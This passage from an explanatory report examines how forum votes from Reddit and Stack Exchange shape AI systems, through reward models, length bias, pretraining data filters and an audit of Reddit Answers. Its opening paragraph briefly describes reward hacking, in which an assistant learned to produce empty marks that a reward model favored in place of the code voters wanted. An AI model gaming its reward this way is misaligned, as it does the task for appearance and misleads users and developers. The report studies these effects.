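Voters presumably wanted the code and didn't mean to reward empty marks. The error arose because the reward model learned to reward a sign of good answers, and the assistant then produced the sign alone. Hugging Face's developers rarely saw this and expected the drift penalty to prevent most of it. The formula shows that, even with the penalty at b = 0.1, an answer that the starting model would write once in a trillion attempts becomes about as likely as all the others together if its reward is 2.8 points higher than theirs.

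The imitation stage makes it harder to measure the votes' effect. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes this stage as ordinary training on text from the forum, so a model can pick up the forum's style before it learns from any comparison. Hugging Face also warns that StackLLaMA may have inherited biases from the topics Stack Exchange covers and the people who write there. To isolate the effect of the votes, researchers have to compare the assistant after imitation with the assistant after reward training.

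In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of length. They used a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers to technical questions. The longer answer had won in 59.6% of the pairs.

| Assistant | Average answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Before training on votes | 203 |
| After training on votes | 257 |
| Trained with length as its only reward | 252 |
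| Trained on votes balanced by length | 148 |

To balance the votes, the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. An assistant trained on the balanced votes wrote shorter answers than it had before any reward training, which is strong evidence that the imbalance had made answers longer. Language models acting as judges preferred these shorter answers to those of the assistant trained on the original votes 57% of the time. But balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting votes from 70% to 62%.

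The judges also preferred the ordinary vote-trained assistant to the starting model 58% of the time, but they preferred an assistant rewarded only for length about as often, at 59%. Most of what the judges liked may therefore have come from length, or from whatever a model adds when it writes more. The vote-trained assistant had also learned something the researchers didn't identify, since about half of its gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length.

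The increase of 54 tokens may understate the effect, because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length. More vote data might also change the result, since the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on millions of Stack Exchange pairs came to select shorter answers. But the experiment shows that an assistant can pick up a stylistic preference from vote labels, and that changing the labels can reverse it.

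### Picking stories by Reddit's taste

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used votes from r/WritingPrompts to train reward models that judge fiction. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and, as in SHP, paired two stories only if the later one had scored higher. The longer story won 65% of these pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer favored either story. That left 43,827 pairs for training.

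The best reward model picked the more popular story in 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested. Careful selection of the pairs mattered more than their number. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule reached at most 65%, and one trained on about a million pairs with the timing rule but without balancing for length reached 70% and strongly favored longer stories.

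Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what the winners had in common. Many winning stories had an unexpected twist, a punchline or wordplay, while many losers felt dry or were hard to follow. Grammatical errors didn't distinguish winners from losers. This was an informal reading by people who knew which stories had won, so it doesn't measure how much voters favor humor.

The researchers then tested the reward model on machine-written stories. For each of 40 prompts, they generated 64 stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the reward model chose the best and the worst. American and British crowdworkers preferred the reward model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. Reddit's taste in stories therefore has some appeal outside Reddit, but 16 points is a small difference between the best and worst of 64 stories.

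Choosing among finished stories changes which story a reader receives, but not the model that writes them. Fein and colleagues suggest that their reward models could help improve a story-writing model, but they didn't train one. If a developer trained one with these reward models, the formula predicts that it would write more twists and punchlines, even for people who asked for a quiet ghost story.

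### Jokes, bluntness and anecdotes remain uncounted

None of these experiments counted jokes, blunt remarks or anecdotes in an assistant's answers before and after training on votes. The claim that assistants pick up Reddit's taste for them rests on the formula and on indirect results, such as the one for length.

Kumar and colleagues trained assistants on votes from 187 subreddits. They compared an assistant that had only imitated winning comments with one that had also learned from pairs of winning and losing comments, giving neither the subreddit's name. GPT-4 judged that the second assistant's answers would get more upvotes in 55% to 63% of cases, depending on the subject. By that measure, the pairs taught the assistant something that imitation had not, though it is uncertain how well GPT-4 can judge what Reddit likes.

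The assistants also seem to learn local taste mainly from the comparisons. When they only imitated comments, adding the subreddit's name made almost no difference except in history, where the assistant given the name won 55% of the time. After training on comparisons, the name helped in every subject. Kumar and colleagues say the resulting answers had a tone better suited to each community, but they support this with selected examples, not measurements.

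Another experiment suggests that a chatbot learns little of what voters like just by imitating upvoted replies. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, trained one small chatbot on about 88,000 Reddit replies with scores of 66 or more and another on about 87,000 with scores of −6 or less. Automatic ratings, on scales from 0 to 1, hardly differed. The chatbot trained on upvoted replies scored 0.92 for fluency, against 0.91 for the other, and 0.84 for safety, against 0.81. The one trained on downvoted replies was rated slightly more engaging, at 0.49 against 0.47.

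The difference is smaller than one would expect between replies that voters loved and replies they hated. People may have downvoted many of the replies for being wrong or for expressing an unwelcome opinion, and the ratings measured neither. They also didn't measure humor or anecdotes, so the two chatbots could have differed in both.

Researchers could count these styles at little expense. They could train the same starting model twice on SHP's pairs, once with the real labels and once with the labels shuffled, so that any change caused by the training procedure alone would appear in both. People who didn't know which assistant was which would then mark the answers that contained a joke or an anecdote. If real labels raised the share of jokes from 10% to 17%, as in the example above, about 400 answers from each assistant would usually be enough to detect the increase. Doubling b should cut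 the increase to about 3 points, so a second run with b doubled would also test the formula.

### Do a group's preferences spread to other topics?

An assistant might also pick up traits of the people who supplied the feedback, even traits unrelated to the answers they judged. Training on cooks' votes about bread, for example, could conceivably affect how an assistant answers questions about religion. This is more plausible because Anthropic researchers found that a model trained on sequences of numbers could acquire a preference for owls if the model that wrote the numbers had that preference.

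Researchers at Stanford tested the idea with PRISM, the dataset in which people ranked chatbots' replies. They took about 600 preference pairs per country from people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations that weren't about values or controversial topics. They trained a separate copy of a very small language model on each country's pairs, at b = 0.1. Then they asked each copy questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people in each country.

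The assistants didn't reliably agree more with the country whose feedback had trained them. On a scale where 1 means identical opinions, the American and British versions were about 0.02 closer to their own country than to the other three. The Chilean version was 0.03 further from its own country than from the others, and the Mexican version was 0.02 further. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. All four versions were closest to American and British opinion, probably because of what the model had learned before this training.

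The American and British versions differed slightly in style. The researchers compared them on 22 measures of writing, such as sentence length and punctuation. Three differed reliably, and chance alone would produce about one. The American version used more colons and slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks. A program that tried to identify the version from all 22 measures was right 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because there were slightly more American samples.

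This result is evidence against a strong effect, but an experiment with 600 pairs and a model of half a billion parameters could easily miss a small one. SHP has hundreds of times as many pairs, and developers train much larger models. The feedback also came from individuals, whereas forum votes combine the tastes of a community whose members may have more in common than two people from the same country.

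### Fourteen datasets, one model

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared vote data with other preference data. They used DPO to train Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. They tested each version on 11 benchmarks, which they grouped into six categories and averaged. The table shows five of the datasets. UltraFeedback consists of machine-written answers with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness.

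| Training data | Average | Truthfulness | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 44.2 |
| SHP-2 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 40.3 | 45.6 |
| Stack Exchange | 57.8 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 44.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.1 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
| LMArena votes, 2024 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 50.7 |
| UltraFeedback, the best | 61.0 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 52.8 |

Training on half a million pairs from SHP-2 left the average benchmark score almost unchanged because gains and losses canceled out. Votes from either source raised truthfulness scores but lowered coding scores, even though Stack Exchange contains a lot of code. This is possibly because its answers often explain a fragment of code, while coding benchmarks require a complete, working program.

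The gain in truthfulness and the drop in coding depended as much on the amount of data and the training method as on the voters. When the researchers used only 60,908 Stack Exchange pairs, the gain in truthfulness disappeared, and the coding score fell by less than 3 points instead of more than 5. With the same pairs and a separate reward model, the coding score rose slightly, to 46.4, and truthfulness fell to 54.2.

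Training on LMArena votes did more harm than training on Reddit votes. It lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, while training on SHP-2, which includes Reddit votes, lowered it only to 90.4. Like the benchmarks for reward models, the evaluation categories don't cover humor or personal stories.

Training on UltraFeedback gave better results than training on either set of votes, with about an eighth as many pairs. Ivison and colleagues recommended AI-generated preference data with a separate rating for each quality, and some later developers have done something similar. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes more than 72,000 examples, some machine-written and some corrected by hand. A model scored them, and the developers kept pairs with a suitable difference between the better and worse answers. Even for humor, *HumorGen* (2026) uses a language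 model's rankings of jokes, not votes, to train a joke-writing model.

Two recipes are too few to show how common this is. Replacing voters with a language model replaces their taste with the model's. GPT-4o, for example, tended to reject short, witty comments that Reddit's voters liked.

Some developers still use votes alongside other training data. The reward models in *EnGRICH* (October 2026) learn partly from LitBench's pairs, so r/WritingPrompts voters continue to influence how new models judge a story.

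## Audits of two other routes: karma filters and Reddit Answers

Votes can also influence AI systems in ways that don't involve a reward model. Developers use votes to help choose training text for language models, and Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, builds its answers mostly from high-scoring comments.

### Three points to enter the training data

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of the raw web is unreadable, and paying people to sort it would cost too much. For GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI relied on Reddit's voters instead (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). It collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma. After OpenAI removed duplicates and Wikipedia articles, the 45 million links yielded about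 8 million documents, called WebText. "Karma" here means the score of the post containing the link, not a user's running total, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) treats 3 karma as a sign that users found a page interesting, "whether educational or funny". A joke could therefore enter the training data as easily as an explanation. Some pages may also have qualified because they had good headlines.

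Most votes don't affect whether a page passes the threshold, since a link with 3 points qualifies just as one with 30,000 does. But when a link has few votes, a single vote can decide whether the page is included.

The result also depends on what Reddit users post. OpenAI didn't release WebText, but *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined a public imitation called OpenWebText. 1% of its websites supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and *The Guardian* supplied the most, at 1.5% each.

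### Which school newspapers scored highest

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to find web pages that resembled text the company already considered good. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter by training a program to distinguish a mix of equal parts OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books from random web pages. The program estimates the probability that a text is high quality.

They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, because they could match each school with data about its area. The table, calculated from their results for 968 schools, shows how the average estimate changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same.

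| Difference between two schools | Change in average estimate |
|---|---|
| County is entirely urban, not entirely rural | +6.9 points |
| 50% of local adults have a college degree, not 20% | +1.8 points |
| Local homes are worth four times as much | +2.0 points |
| School has four times as many students | +1.2 points |
| School is public, not private | +1.5 points |

A school with all five advantages would score about 13 points higher than one with none. But all the features in the analysis together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

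An article's subject mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the estimate by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The comparison of schools didn't account for subject, so students in different places may write about different things.

Nobody rated the articles, so the researchers can't rule out that newspapers in wealthier areas are better written. However, the filter's scores matched other measures of quality poorly. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites got similar scores, and the scores for English-exam essays were much more closely related to the exam question than to the examiners' grades.

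The test can't show how much of this comes from votes, because Reddit links supplied only a third of the good examples. Researchers could find out by training one filter on pages whose links reached 3 points and another on pages whose links didn't. If both gave urban schools higher scores, the cause would more likely be what people post on Reddit than how they vote. Gururangan and colleagues' results show whose writing a filter would keep, but they didn't train a language model on the filtered text to see how it would write.

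### How developers filter text now

Some newer filters use votes less directly. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes one trained on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples were instructions with responses, mostly machine-written, and the other half came from r/explainlikeimfive. Each Reddit example paired a question with its top-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least 5. The filter learned which words and word pairs distinguish the good examples, and the developers kept the 10% of a large web collection that it scored highest.

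In one comparison, filtering raised a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 25.5% to 38.3%. Guessing would score 25%. But the filter also favors text that looks like an exam. *Gaperon* (2025) estimates that keeping only the filter's top 5% of pages would make any leaked test questions about 20 times as common in the training data, so developers should check whether leaks explain such gains.

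The voters' choices between answers probably have little effect on this filter. It only had to distinguish explanations from random web pages, and the second-best answer in a thread would usually contain the same kinds of words as the best. Researchers could check this by replacing the top answers with random ones from the same threads and seeing whether the filter still selects the same pages.

The forum's habits clearly affect how pages score. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists "Edit:" and "ELI5", the subreddit's nickname, among the terms that most raise a page's score.

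Developers have used the filter widely. According to *Gaperon*, they used it to select training data for OLMo 2, an open language model. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second filter, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes its performance as strong. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes another simple quality filter, but ranks each page only against pages on the same topic. That should prevent it from favoring politics over food, but not from favoring one style of writing.

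Votes can also determine which Reddit comments are in a model's pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), a public collection of training text, leaves out comments with fewer than 3 votes or fewer than 500 characters. The length limit excludes one-line jokes, however popular.

Filters that don't use votes also favor some writing styles over others. For the FineWeb-Edu collection, a language model graded sample pages on how educational they were, and a smaller model was trained to predict those grades. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The average grade rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5. Across the three filters they tested, roughly 5% to 7% of pages would go from rejected to accepted because of the new style alone.

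*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compares how often African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, appears in different collections.

| Collection | How developers chose the text | Documents in African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Web pages, without the filters described here | 0.12% |
| OpenWebText | Reddit links with enough votes | 0.03% |
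| DCLM-Baseline | *DataComp-LM*'s filter | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Model's grades for educational value | 0.0009% |

The percentages are rough because software identified the documents. When native speakers checked a sample from another collection, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the documents. Still, the collection with by far the lowest share was chosen without votes.

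### How Reddit Answers chooses comments

To answer a question, Reddit Answers retrieves posts from across the site, selects comments from their threads, and writes a single answer with quotations and links. Goyal and colleagues audited it by submitting each of their 10,000 questions three times in a row.

They repeated the questions because Reddit Answers doesn't always find the same posts. Two runs used identical posts 42% of the time for questions from large subreddits and 25% of the time for questions from small ones. When the posts were identical, the answers usually were too, so the choice of sources largely determines what a user reads.

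Scores seem to matter at two stages. The researchers had shortened real Reddit posts into questions, so they knew at least one relevant thread for each question. The odds that the tool retrieved that thread were roughly 11% to 16% higher for each doubling of its post's score.

Scores mattered much more when the tool selected comments. An increase of one standard deviation in a comment's score rank within its thread multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88, the largest effect in that analysis. That would raise a 5% chance of selection to 13%.

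| | Selected comments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median score rank in the thread | 91st percentile | 45th percentile (unselected comments) |
| Median time after the post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours (unselected comments) |
| Replied directly to the post | 92% | 53% (all comments) |
| Score of zero or less | 0.53% | 5.1% (all comments) |

Comments with scores of zero or less were therefore about a tenth as common among those selected. A tool like this would rarely quote dissent where voters downvote it, as in some political forums.

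The audit can't prove that the tool uses scores. A comment could both attract upvotes and suit the tool because it answers the question well. The effect of score rank was almost unchanged, at 2.86, when the researchers compared only direct replies to the post, but some direct replies still answer the question better than others.

If Reddit Answers uses scores or page order, lucky early votes could matter more than they do for a reward model, where such luck mostly averages out, because Reddit Answers can show a user the lucky comment itself.

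### What the tool inherits and what it adds

The tool favored formal comments and disfavored those that drew on personal experience. Voters in these threads had the same preferences, so the tool could have reproduced them just by choosing high-scoring comments. To check, Goyal and colleagues estimated each effect twice, first accounting only for comment length, then also for score rank, posting time and whether the comment replied directly to the post.

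The table shows how an increase of one standard deviation in each trait multiplied a comment's odds of selection. A number below 1 means the tool was less likely to select comments with more of that trait.

| Trait | First estimate | Second estimate | Share explained by score, time and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal language | 1.49 | 1.21 | 51% |
| Personal experience | 0.79 | 0.86 | 37% |
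| Positive emotion | 0.80 | 0.92 | 64% |

The comments' existing visibility therefore accounts for about half of the preference for formal language and more than a third of the effect against personal experience. The tool seems to have added the rest. These shares probably overstate what it inherited from voters' taste, because visibility also depends on posting time and position in the thread.

The remaining effects could also have unmeasured causes, such as how directly a comment answers the question. The researchers estimate that these would have to be about six times as strong as the measured causes to explain away the effect against personal experience, and 2.7 times as strong for formal language. The effect of positive emotion is less certain, since it almost disappeared among direct replies.

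Voters slightly favored toxic comments, but among comments with similar visibility, the tool was less likely to select toxic ones. The two effects roughly canceled out, so overall, toxicity made no clear difference to whether the tool selected a comment.

### Personal stories lose the word "I"

The tool then rewrites what it has selected. Goyal and colleagues compared its answers to 1,000 of the questions with the comments it had quoted. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the comments but only 0.06% in the answers.

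Voters probably have little to do with this change, because other AI systems write in much the same way. When the researchers gave the same questions to two general-purpose models and required them to search the web, first-person words made up 0.3% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.9% of GPT-5's.

Some of the loss is unavoidable, since "I had this surgery" would be untrue in a summary's own voice. A summary could still keep the story by using "one person who had this surgery needed six weeks off work". But words about the past also fell, from 2.7% to 0.9%, which suggests many of the stories disappeared along with the pronouns. Readers can still find some of them in the quotations and links.

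Removing the first person can make one person's experience look like general advice. If "I stopped taking it and felt fine" becomes "You can stop taking it," readers can't tell that the evidence is a single case. The audit didn't test whether readers trust the second version more.

### General-purpose models rarely cited Reddit

Most people who ask an AI system for advice don't use Reddit Answers, so the audit also checked whether the two general-purpose models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, drew on Reddit. When web search was optional, GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%. When search was required, none of GPT-4o-mini's 2,105 citations and only seven of GPT-5's 2,065 led to Reddit. Across both conditions, 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) did. The models cited institutions such as the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service much more often.

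The preferences found in Reddit Answers therefore can't have had much direct effect on the sources these models cited. However, the test covered only two OpenAI models, and the company has since released newer ones. The researchers also tested the models through the API, and the consumer versions may search differently. Citation counts also don't measure what a model learned from Reddit during training.
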